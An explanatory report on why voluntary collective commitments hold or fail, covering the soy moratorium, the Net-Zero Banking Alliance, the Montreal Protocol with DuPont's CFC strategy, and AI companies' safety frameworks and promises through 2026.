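Rausch and colleagues prefer to keep the 2008 date and have the government publish a list of farms with no clearing since then, which an existing decree allows. Buyers could consult the list without sharing information about their suppliers with one another. But they would still need to refuse soy from farms not on it, and under the August ruling a state could take away their tax breaks for doing so.

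### Deforestation since the traders left

Deforestation has fallen since the agreement collapsed. The Brazilian Amazon lost 3,335 square kilometres of forest between August 2025 and July 2026, the least since records began in 1988. This was 42% less than in the previous year, and the loss in the Cerrado fell by 24% (Neves, 2026, *Desmatamento cai ao menor nível desde 1988 na Amazônia e no Cerrado*).

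The fall was especially large in Mato Grosso. NovoEste's *Desmatamento na Amazônia cai 36,87% no último ano* (2026) reports that the government's satellite alerts, which are quicker but less complete than the annual count, covered 49% less land there than in the year before. If the traders' withdrawal had set off an immediate rush to clear land for soy, Mato Grosso would have been the most likely place to see it.

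These figures are a poor test of the longer-term forecast. The traders belonged to the agreement for the first five of the twelve months, and a landowner may take several years to turn cleared forest into a soy field. Enforcement was also unusually strong. The forecast is of how much more forest Brazil will lose without the agreement than with it, so it could prove correct even while total deforestation falls.

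An extra 1.4 million hectares over ten years would average 1,400 square kilometres a year, about two-fifths of the area cleared in the Amazon in the latest year. An increase of that size would be easy to see if enforcement stayed the same. Lima, the official responsible for deforestation control, expected legal clearing for soy to grow, but from a small base of about 10% to 15% of all forest loss. He thought total deforestation could keep falling, though more slowly, if the government kept up its efforts.

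## The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, 2021 to 2025

In April 2021, 43 banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance and promised to help bring greenhouse gas emissions to net zero by 2050, meaning that the world would remove as much from the air as it releases. Unlike the soy traders, they did not promise to turn any customer away. The alliance closed in October 2025. A year earlier, it had 144 members in 44 countries, with about 41% of the world's banking assets, according to Sustainability Online's *Withdrawal of banks from climate alliances risks eroding public trust* (2025).

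### What the banks signed

A bank's offices emit little. The bank affects the climate mainly through the companies it lends to and invests in. Its financed emissions are its share of those companies' emissions. A bank that provides a tenth of a steelmaker's funding might count a tenth of the steelmaker's emissions as its own.

Each member's chief executive signed a statement published by UNEP FI, the United Nations body that hosted the alliance. The bank then had 18 months to set its first targets for 2030, starting with the industries in its portfolio that polluted most. After 36 months its targets had to cover all or most of nine sectors, including coal, oil and gas, power generation, steel and farming. It also had to publish a plan for meeting the targets and report its progress every year. The targets had to be consistent with limiting global warming to 1.5 °C, but a "comply or explain"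 rule let a bank deviate if it explained why.

Most members met the early deadlines. UNEP FI's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance 2024 Progress Report* (2024) says that 97% of the banks due to set targets by May 2024 had done so, and 65% of those due to publish plans had published them. Neither figure measures the change in financed emissions, for which the report gave no total because too few banks had supplied comparable numbers. UNEP FI did not audit the information the banks supplied.

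The alliance could do little to a member that fell short. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) notes that it could remove a bank for failing to report, but that it was unclear whether a bank would face any penalty for missing its targets. The members also selected the steering group that oversaw the alliance. Because each bank set its targets independently, one member could lend to a company that another had refused.

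### When another bank makes the loan

Suppose a company wants to borrow $100 million to build a coal plant. One bank turns down the loan, which would have earned it $1 million a year, and a rival lends on the same terms. The company builds the plant and emits as much as it would have anyway. The first bank can report lower financed emissions, but the rival now earns the $1 million a year. The first bank could also lower its reported emissions by selling its existing coal loans to the rival, which again wouldn't change how much the borrowers emit.

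A bank's refusal to lend matters more when the company can't easily raise the money elsewhere. If the remaining lenders charge 8% instead of 6%, a $100 million loan costs $2 million more a year, and a plant that was barely worth building may no longer be worth it. Amazon farmers had few buyers outside the soy moratorium, but banks outside the alliance held nearly three-fifths of the world's banking assets, and large companies can also raise money by selling bonds.

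Coal companies have fewer financing options than most companies. Green and Vallée (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, explain that coal projects need a lot of capital and that the companies depend on banks with which they have long relationships. When banks adopted policies to withdraw from coal, these companies found few replacements, and their power plants became more likely to close. Green and Vallée estimate that the policies prevented 0.62 billion tonnes of emissions. So a rival won't always make the loan. But these were individual banks' policies to stop financing one industry, and the alliance never required its members to adopt them.

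### Whether members lent differently

Sastry and colleagues tested whether joining the alliance changed what banks did. They used the European Central Bank's register of business loans in the eurozone, which covers nearly every company that owes a bank more than €25,000. Their data from 2018 to 2023 included 34 members and 297 other banks. A simple comparison of the two groups would have been misleading because the members were far larger on average and lent a greater share of their money to mining, a category that includes coal, oil and gas.

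Suppose a steelmaker borrows from an alliance member that has a target for steel and from a bank outside the alliance. If the steelmaker needs less money, both loans should shrink. If the member's loan shrinks by 10% and the other bank's by 4%, the member may be withdrawing from steel, or it may be lending less to everybody. To tell these apart, Sastry and colleagues also looked at industries for which the member had no target. If the member's loan to a hotel chain shrank by 5 percentage points more than the other bank's, only 1 point of the 6-point difference in steel would suggest that the member was acting on its target.

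On this comparison, members' lending to the sectors they had targeted rose by about 1%, which is indistinguishable from no change. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a cut of more than 2.7%. Members didn't charge these borrowers noticeably more either, and they became slightly more likely than other banks to take on new clients in the targeted sectors.

Sastry and colleagues found no sign that members had helped polluting clients to change, which many banks argue can do more good than abandoning them. Companies whose main lender joined the alliance were no more likely to set their own climate target. Among 844 companies in the EU's carbon market, which have to monitor their emissions, those that borrowed mainly from members did not cut emissions any faster than the rest.

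Some of these results are less certain than others. In the strictest comparison, members could have cut their lending to mining companies in the eurozone by as much as an eighth without the study detecting it. The figures on loans for renewable power are also too imprecise to rule out a large increase. The data end in 2023, when ten of the 34 members had not yet set any targets. UNEP FI had earlier told campaigners that it was "premature" to accuse banks of breaking a promise they had only just made. That was fair at the time, but a bank that meant to cut its financed emissions substantially by 2030 would probably have started to change its lending by 2023.

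An earlier set of promises did affect lending. In *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel*, Kacperczyk and Peydró (2024) used data on 2,216 companies worldwide to study banks that committed between 2015 and 2018 to the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets. When a bank made a commitment, the debt of its high-emitting borrowers fell, and they did not make up the difference from other lenders. A company with emissions one standard deviation above the average had about 5.5% less debt and 4% less investment than a similar company whose banks had made no commitment.

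However, the heavy emitters that lost credit did not cut their emissions more than other companies. Their environmental ratings improved, mainly because they talked more about opportunities such as clean technology. Kacperczyk and Peydró suggest that these companies may have given up some of their cleaner assets and kept the dirty ones. Lending less to a polluter can also leave it with less money for cleaner equipment.

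The effect on credit shrinks by more than a third, and is no longer statistically significant, when the comparison allows for trends within narrowly defined industries. Kacperczyk and Peydró think the early commitments had more effect than the alliance because banks made them before such promises became normal. That is plausible, but their study also covered a different kind of loan, different years and banks from more countries, so the difference in effect may have other causes.

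*Walking the Talk?* (2025) gives a more favourable picture of banks in 33 low- and middle-income countries, based on surveys of 644 chief executives and heads of credit. Banks that had signed international climate initiatives had stronger green lending practices, and their clients were more likely to invest in green measures. But banks that already cared about the environment may have been the ones that signed. The same selection problem complicated the studies of Responsible Care.

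### How the alliance came apart

The largest members had shown their power over the alliance well before it collapsed. In 2022 some American banks threatened to leave because a UN campaign that accredited the alliance's pledges wanted them to phase out coal, oil and gas. By February 2023 the campaign's requirements no longer applied, which frustrated Triodos, a Dutch member that wanted stricter rules.

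The departures began in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the US presidential election (ESG Dive, 2025; Vontobel, *Trump dunks on the NZBA with Wall Street exodus*).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 to early January 2025 | Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo leave, followed by Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley |
| 7 January 2025 | JPMorgan Chase leaves, the last of the six largest US banks |
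| By the end of January | Canada's six largest banks leave |
| April | Members vote to loosen the 1.5 °C requirement |
| July and August | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave |
| 27 August | The alliance pauses its work and starts a vote on its future |
| 3 October | The alliance closes after members vote to end it |

The departure of the American and Canadian banks cut the alliance's assets by 22%, according to *What does the NZBA exodus tell us about banks' climate ambitions?*, an analysis by ABN AMRO, another Dutch member. Sustainability Online puts the loss at 39%.

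In April the remaining members tried to make it easier for banks to stay in the alliance. They stopped requiring targets to fit the 1.5 °C limit and turned the target-setting rules into recommendations. Triodos left because it thought the change had gone too far, according to Aubineau (2025), an analyst at the campaign group BankTrack. HSBC, Barclays and UBS also left, despite the looser rules. About 120 banks were still members when the alliance closed.

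### Why the banks left

All six big US banks left between Trump's election and his inauguration, which points to American politics as a cause. Republicans in Congress had spent two years investigating climate groups in finance and had called them a "cartel", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Banks and Asset Managers Abandon the Goal of Net Zero* (2025). Argus Media's *US banks withdraw from global climate alliance* (2025) notes that JPMorgan gave no reason for leaving. But American banks had already raised concerns about legal risk in 2022, when a Democrat was president, so the election seems to have made an existing worry more urgent.

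Another possibility is that the promise had become too expensive to keep. *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance* (Yildirim and Vanwalleghem, 2026) found that the founding members' shares fell by about 2% when they joined, and concluded that investors thought the promise credible but costly. Because the founders all joined at the launch, other news about banks at the time could have contributed to the fall. Later signings had no significant effect on share prices.

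The alliance's rules were also about to become more demanding. Members had agreed in 2024 to extend their targets, by November 2025, to the bonds and shares they help clients sell. This would have mattered most to banks with large investment-banking businesses, such as Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and may have encouraged them to leave. But it can't explain why HSBC, Barclays and UBS left after the alliance had turned its rules into recommendations.

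A third view is that the promise had never bound anyone. The lending study supports this for eurozone banks, though it did not cover the American ones. The American banks' behaviour after they left also fits this view. Wells Fargo dropped its climate targets, but the other five kept theirs, according to Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. Researchers who interviewed more than 80 executives and campaigners argued similarly, in an article republished by Changemakr Asia, that such alliances had never made much business sense and that the puzzle was why they had flourished at all.

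Reputation may be part of the answer. Sastry and colleagues found that members' environmental, social and governance ratings, which many investors use, rose by more than half a grade after the alliance began. A bank could gain from this without changing its lending. Public membership pleased investors, but it also gave politicians something to attack, whatever the bank did with its loans.

Weak rules and political pressure therefore explain different parts of the collapse. The election made membership riskier for American banks, and the alliance had given them little reason to accept that risk. In the lake example, each member of the stable group of four stays because the other three would stop cutting pollution if it left. A bank had no such reason to stay if its fellow members weren't changing their lending.

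### How each exit made the next one easier

The order in which banks left suggests that early departures also encouraged later ones. Suppose that, on an arbitrary scale, the legal and political harm from staying in the alliance is 6 for an American bank, 4 for a Canadian bank and 2 for a European bank. The first bank to leave suffers a harm of 5 from criticism by customers and campaigners. This is less than 6, so the American bank leaves. After six American banks have gone, another departure is less newsworthy, and the harm from leaving falls to 3. The Canadian bank, which would have stayed if nobody else had moved, then leaves too. If that reduces the harm from leaving to 1, the European bank follows.

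Share prices offer some support for this. Hartanto et al. studied 102 listed banks and found that, on average, leaving had no clear effect on a bank's own share price. But the remaining members' shares fell on several of the dates banks left. Investors seem to have thought that membership was worth less, or would cost more, once others had gone.

The banks could have left in the same order without influencing one another. American banks faced the most pressure from Washington, and the Canadian and European banks that left also did business in the United States. Each may have reacted to American politics at its own pace. This explains less well why banks with little American business voted to close the alliance when they could have continued without the banks that had left.

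### What remained

Asset managers, which invest other people's money, had a similar group, the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative. BlackRock, the largest of them, left in January 2025, while eleven states were suing it and two rivals over their coal investments. BlackRock told clients that membership had brought legal inquiries but "didn't impact the way we managed client portfolios". The initiative suspended its work on 13 January. After the banks' alliance closed that October, Minerva Analytics reported that the asset managers' group was due to send its members a revised commitment by the end of the year.

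UNEP FI continued to update the banks' guidance after their alliance ended. In October 2025 it published a fourth version, which removed the references to the alliance and its signatories. Between January and March 2026 it added advice on setting targets for cement, aviation and shipping. Any bank can use the guidance without signing a commitment or reporting to other banks.

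## The Montreal Protocol and the makers of ozone-depleting chemicals

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The treaty binds countries, but a small number of companies made the chemicals it controls. Those companies opposed limits for more than a decade, but in 1988 the largest, DuPont, said the treaty was not strict enough.

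### Twelve years of opposition

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could rise into the upper atmosphere, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Companies used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and cleaning solvents. Congress held hearings that year. According to Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, Congress dealt first with "nonessential uses", which had readily available substitutes, and the United States ended the use of CFCs in aerosols in 1978. World production dipped but was rising again by the early 1980s. In 1985 it came to 2.28 billion pounds, about 30% of it American, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*.

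DuPont said in the 1970s that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, but it did not think the existing evidence showed this. In 1980, when the EPA was considering wider controls, DuPont helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an industry group, to oppose them. *Du Pont*, Greenpeace's hostile account of the company, says that DuPont suspended its research into substitutes once Ronald Reagan became president because it no longer expected the government to act.

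The company's own *DuPont Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon/Ozone/Greenhouse Issues* (1986) is consistent with part of this. It explained that alternatives existed for some uses, and that companies already made one of them, CFC-22, in large quantities. But no one had a market or regulatory reason to redesign equipment for CFC-22 or to bring the other candidates to market. Like the firm that installs the only filter on the lake, a producer that switched alone would have had higher costs than its rivals, and the damage to the ozone layer would have been almost the same.

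### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont changed its position twice. In 1986 it supported worldwide limits on production. In early March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the company still opposed ending production. Later that month it called for a total phase-out but gave no date for stopping. It said the 50% cuts in the new treaty would not prevent serious damage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

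Smith (1998) points out in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* that the same people ran the company throughout, so new management can't explain the change. The company itself said that the science had changed. In December 1986, Montague reported in an environmental newsletter that a spokesman had cited the discovery of a 40% drop in ozone over the South Pole and evidence that CFCs destroy ozone. British scientists had announced this "ozone hole" in 1985, but researchers had not yet established that CFCs caused it, so the science only partly explains the company's position in 1986. It better explains 1988, when DuPont reversed its position within days of a NASA-organised panel reporting that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well.

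The threat of American regulation fits the 1986 change better. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to act on its own finding that CFCs were dangerous, and won a settlement that set a deadline for a decision. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* says the Reagan administration knew that, without a treaty, American companies would be the only ones barred from using CFCs. The group has an interest in stressing its lawsuit, but the threat would explain why DuPont asked for worldwide limits.

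Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, put more weight on profit. The patents on CFCs had expired in the 1940s, and making them was becoming less profitable. Suppose a pound of CFC sells for 60 cents and costs 55 cents to make, while a substitute costs $2. Nobody will buy the substitute as long as CFCs are on sale. If every country bans CFCs, a company that knows how to make the substitute may be able to sell it for $2.50 and earn 50 cents a pound instead of 5. An American ban alone would be worth much less to the company, because foreign manufacturers could keep using the cheap chemical.

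The profits from substitutes probably became attractive to DuPont only when regulation began to look likely. Some European officials suspected at the time that the company already had a substitute and wanted a treaty in order to sell it. But the most promising chemicals still needed years of safety testing, and DuPont had once stopped working on them, which it would hardly have done if it had been counting on them all along.

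According to some accounts, DuPont also feared lawsuits. Asbestos claims had recently driven a large American manufacturer into bankruptcy, and people with skin cancer might one day have sued the makers of CFCs. The risk would have grown after the NASA panel's report, since DuPont could no longer easily argue that the danger was unproven. The evidence for this motive is mostly circumstantial.

Historians also disagree about whether governments or companies led the way. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, objects to the usual story, in which governments set standards and industry has to innovate to meet them. He grants it some truth but stresses the power companies had because they controlled the technology. Maxwell and Briscoe also treat DuPont's interests as central, though they think the ozone hole and the threat of American rules played a part. The timing suggests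 that the regulatory threat mattered most in 1986 and the science in 1988. The prospect of selling substitutes made both of DuPont's changes of position much easier.

### How the treaty works

The original treaty froze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, then required a 20% cut from 1993 and a 50% cut from 1998. Poorer countries that used little of these chemicals had ten more years to comply. The parties can tighten the schedule without negotiating a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010.

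Members also had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, beginning a year after it took effect. They later had to stop exporting CFCs to those countries and importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty could avoid these bans by showing that it was following the treaty's rules.

The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals, had ratified it. Enough countries did so for it to take effect in January 1989.

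The poorer countries had done little to cause the damage, and some of them, including China and India, at first stayed out of the treaty. In 1990 the parties created a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. They planned to give it $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined, which both did by 1992. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it left over from earlier years, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat.

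### How the trade ban changes the choice

Barrett, whose treaty model produced the stable group of four firms on the lake, also analysed the Montreal Protocol. He argued that the trade ban gave countries a reason to join that they otherwise lacked, and that the threshold made it safe to join first.

Suppose ten identical countries face the same payoffs as the firms on the lake. Giving up CFCs costs a country 10 and brings every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. Now suppose the treaty also bans trade between members and outsiders. For every pair of countries with one inside the treaty and one outside, the ban costs each of them 2.

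| Other countries that have joined | Gain to a country that joins | Gain to a country that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −25 | 0 |
| 3 | −10 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 10 | 7 |
| 9 | 20 | 9 |

Without the ban, a country would gain 7 by staying out, whatever the others did. With the ban, a country that joins can trade freely with the members but loses trade with the outsiders. When six others have joined, joining lets a country keep 12 from trade with members but loses it 6 from trade with outsiders. The net benefit of 6 is less than the 7 it would gain by staying out, so it doesn't join. When seven have joined, the net benefit is 10 and joining becomes the better choice. The last country to decide would lose 11 by refusing.

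Under the same ban, the first country to join would lose a lot. But if the treaty has a threshold and takes effect only when eight countries have ratified it, a country can ratify early without giving up anything until seven others have ratified too. Then each member gets 10 and would get only 7 by leaving, so the members have good reason to stay and the other two have good reason to join.

Members also lose trade under a trade ban, so it works only if they are willing to impose it. Barrett thought the threat of a ban was believable because, without one, factories could move to countries outside the treaty and sell their goods back to members that had given up CFCs. Industries in member countries therefore had their own reasons to want the ban enforced.

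The ban's effect is hard to measure because countries joined before members had to use it much. South Korea, which had been building up its own CFC production, is the usual example of a country that joined partly to avoid the ban. But it joined in 1992, when money from the fund and better substitutes were also making membership more attractive. The protocol now has 198 parties.

### Why the case was easier than most

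The United States also faced an easier problem than the firms in the lake example, each of which lost money by acting alone. The EPA estimated that carrying out the treaty's cuts would cost the country $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Barrett drew attention to a second estimate, for the case in which only the United States made the cuts. The cost was the same and the benefits were still $1,373 billion. These figures depend heavily on how one values lives saved over more than a century, but even a tenth of the benefits from acting alone would have been more than six times the cost.

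Few companies had to change. DuPont alone made 20% to 25% of the world's CFCs, according to the Environmental Research Foundation's *RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News #3* (1986), yet CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales. CFCs had far more buyers than producers, but the buyers needed cold food and clean circuit boards, not CFCs in particular. The producers could also hope to sell them the replacements.

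A 1987 US government memo in the National Security Archive describes how some agencies, including the Interior Department, still tried to block the treaty, partly by demanding compulsory verification and the participation of most or all countries that might produce CFCs. The State Department considered both desirable but thought the treaty was worth having without them. Those countries eventually joined, but verification remained a weakness because the treaty relied on countries to report their own production and consumption.

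### Results

The treaty's parties have phased out 99.5% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, the Ozone Secretariat's head said in November 2026. The amount of these substances in the air over Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to its level before the ozone hole. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 scientific assessment cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). The next assessment may change those dates. Its executive summary is already out and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

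The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades, and the weather can hide the recovery in any one year. The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, attributed its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. One scientist estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been as high as in 2000.

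The treaty also has a gap in that it doesn't limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Negotiators expected this use to decline and only about 0.5% of the chemicals to escape. But the use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% escapes. A study described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) estimates that these leaks could delay recovery outside the polar regions by seven years, to about 2073. Without the delay, the study's date would be about 2066, still much later than the 2040 in the official assessment, so the two evidently measure recovery in different ways.

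Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners, don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to amend the protocol to reduce HFCs as well, and 176 of the 198 parties have ratified the amendment (allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026)).

### The missing CFC-11

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam, and countries reported almost no production. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked some, but the leaks should have shrunk every year. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues at NOAA reported that emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, after 2012, so somebody was apparently making the chemical again.

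Measurements in Hawaii pointed to eastern Asia. That summer, campaigners and journalists found foam makers in China who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby used air samples from South Korea and Japan, along with models of the wind, to trace the gas. They found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly around Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. The rest may have come from other parts of China or from countries too far away for the stations to detect.

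China increased its inspections and closed illegal plants. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and emissions from eastern China returned to roughly their earlier level. The researchers concluded that the decline had probably prevented a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

It helped that scientists could detect the cheating without anyone's permission and that the Chinese government was willing to act against its own factories. The trade ban played no part in this, because it applies to countries outside the treaty and China was a member. The cheating had still gone on for about five years before anyone reported it, and the scientists could locate much of it only because two stations happened to be downwind.

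A similar discrepancy has since appeared with HFC-23, one of the most potent greenhouse gases the treaty covers. Emissions estimated from the amount in the atmosphere are larger than those countries report. In November 2026 the parties asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily. They also discussed building more monitoring stations, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on terms for the host countries.

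## AI companies' safety promises from 2023 to mid-2026

AI companies recognised early that safety could become a commons problem. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) warned that companies might rush out unsafe systems because they feared a rival would reach the market first, even if all of them preferred to release safe ones. The researchers expected companies to take precautions more readily if they were confident their competitors would too. They thought cooperation would be easier if a company had little to gain by cutting corners and little to lose if another company did.

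### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. The other commitments covered rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labels for AI-generated sound and images, public reports, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change.

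The commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues. The White House set no penalties and appointed nobody to check on the companies. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so a company behind the leaders might have had no obligations under it. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain which risks the company would consider intolerable and how it would avoid them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not avoid those risks.

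Such a framework sets "if-then" rules. The company chooses some dangerous abilities, such as helping a person with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, and tests new models for them. If a model crosses the threshold, the company must add safeguards, such as software that blocks answers about weapons, and tighten security for the model's weights. Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 also required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safety measures (quoted in PC Gamer).

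Several companies met the Seoul deadline. Google DeepMind (2025) published a new version of its framework days before the Paris summit and presented it as a contribution to the effort begun in Seoul. But at least three months after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted only twelve developers with published policies, so at least eight of the 20 signatories were missing from its count. The Seoul commitments did not prompt all twelve policies, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted frameworks before signing.

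Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum has published technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice and gives members a place to exchange information about risks.

### Whether companies kept their promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders test its model for dangers. Two researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers and settled the rest with their colleagues.

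| Share of questions answered yes | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 50–53% | IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The companies scored 53% on average. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%. This doesn't show that the Forum improved their behaviour, because its members are among the largest companies in the field and train the most capable models, so they had more reason to do this work and more staff to write about it. All six were also among the first seven companies to sign. The seventh, Inflection, was not a member and scored 37%, so signing early did not guarantee a high score.

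Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%. That average is inflated because companies that made no such products received full marks. The eight that did make them averaged 84%, still the highest result for any commitment. All 16 companies also reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme to detect threats from its own staff. The next lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. This is more surprising, since a company that offers such rewards has every reason to publicise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested their models for every kind of risk named in the commitments, and only they got credit for sharing private information with the government.

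Some of the low scores may reflect secrecy more than neglect. A company might guard its weights well without saying how, since details could help a thief. Apart from the commitment on public reports, the companies had not promised to disclose what they did. Some commitments also made little sense for certain signatories, such as those that mostly used other companies' models and had few weights of their own to protect.

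The scoring was generous in other ways. Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. All 16 companies got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a government consortium, though Wang and colleagues weren't sure its members shared anything about risks there.

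More importantly, the scores don't measure what the promises changed. Researchers could compare Responsible Care members with other chemical companies because the law required both to report their toxic releases. Nobody has comparable data on AI companies from before and after July 2023. A company that already tested its models would score well without doing anything new. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report within about six months, explaining what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

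MIT Technology Review had reached similar conclusions earlier, when it questioned the first seven signatories a year after they signed. It found progress on testing and on labelling AI-generated content, but less on sharing information and rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow for a competitor being less careful. OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, announcing that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

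OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for loosening the company's safeguards in response to a rival's actions. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, judge that loosening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it must also remain "more protective than the other AI developer" and provide evidence that it has done so.

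The reasoning is sound in some cases. Suppose three companies' safeguards each stop nine out of ten attempts to misuse a model, and a fourth company releases an equally capable model that stops none. Attackers can use the fourth model, so the other companies' safeguards prevent little harm. Similarly, a bank that refuses a coal loan prevents little harm if a rival will lend on the same terms.

But each of the three careful companies can make this argument about its own model, much as each of Hardin's herdsmen could say that one more cow would make little difference to the pasture. If all three loosen their safeguards, their models will remain easier to misuse even if a government later forces the fourth company to withdraw its own. OpenAI's last condition would stop it from becoming the least careful company but would still allow the least careful company to set the standard. Fortune (2025)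 reported that the clause drew criticism.

OpenAI's advisory group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it makes ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not apply the competitor clause's conditions to these decisions, so a rival's behaviour may lower the standard more easily through them than through the clause.

Anthropic made a bigger change on 24 February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause. It now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose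 its ability to do safety research.

In an explanation published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Tests of biological knowledge had become too ambiguous to prove a model either safe or dangerous. The US government had shown little interest in safety rules. Some of the security that more powerful models would need was beyond any single company, and a RAND report described the highest level as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

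An executive told TIME, as Semafor reported, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Readers disagreed about how much had changed. Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. But many people had understood the promise to pause as binding, and it mattered most in the situation that Anthropic now gave as its reason for dropping it.

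In its current policy, Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving AI that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers or that dramatically speeds up AI progress. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed those measures, and will delay its model until it can.

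Suppose Anthropic has four close competitors, three careful and one careless. Anthropic has no clear lead, and not all its competitors have strong safety measures, so neither promise applies. A commons problem would lead us to expect roughly this situation. The Montreal Protocol took effect once countries with two-thirds of consumption had ratified it, but a single careless company can release Anthropic from the promise that depends on its competitors' safety measures. For that promise to apply, Anthropic would also need strong evidence about those measures, which competitors may keep secret.

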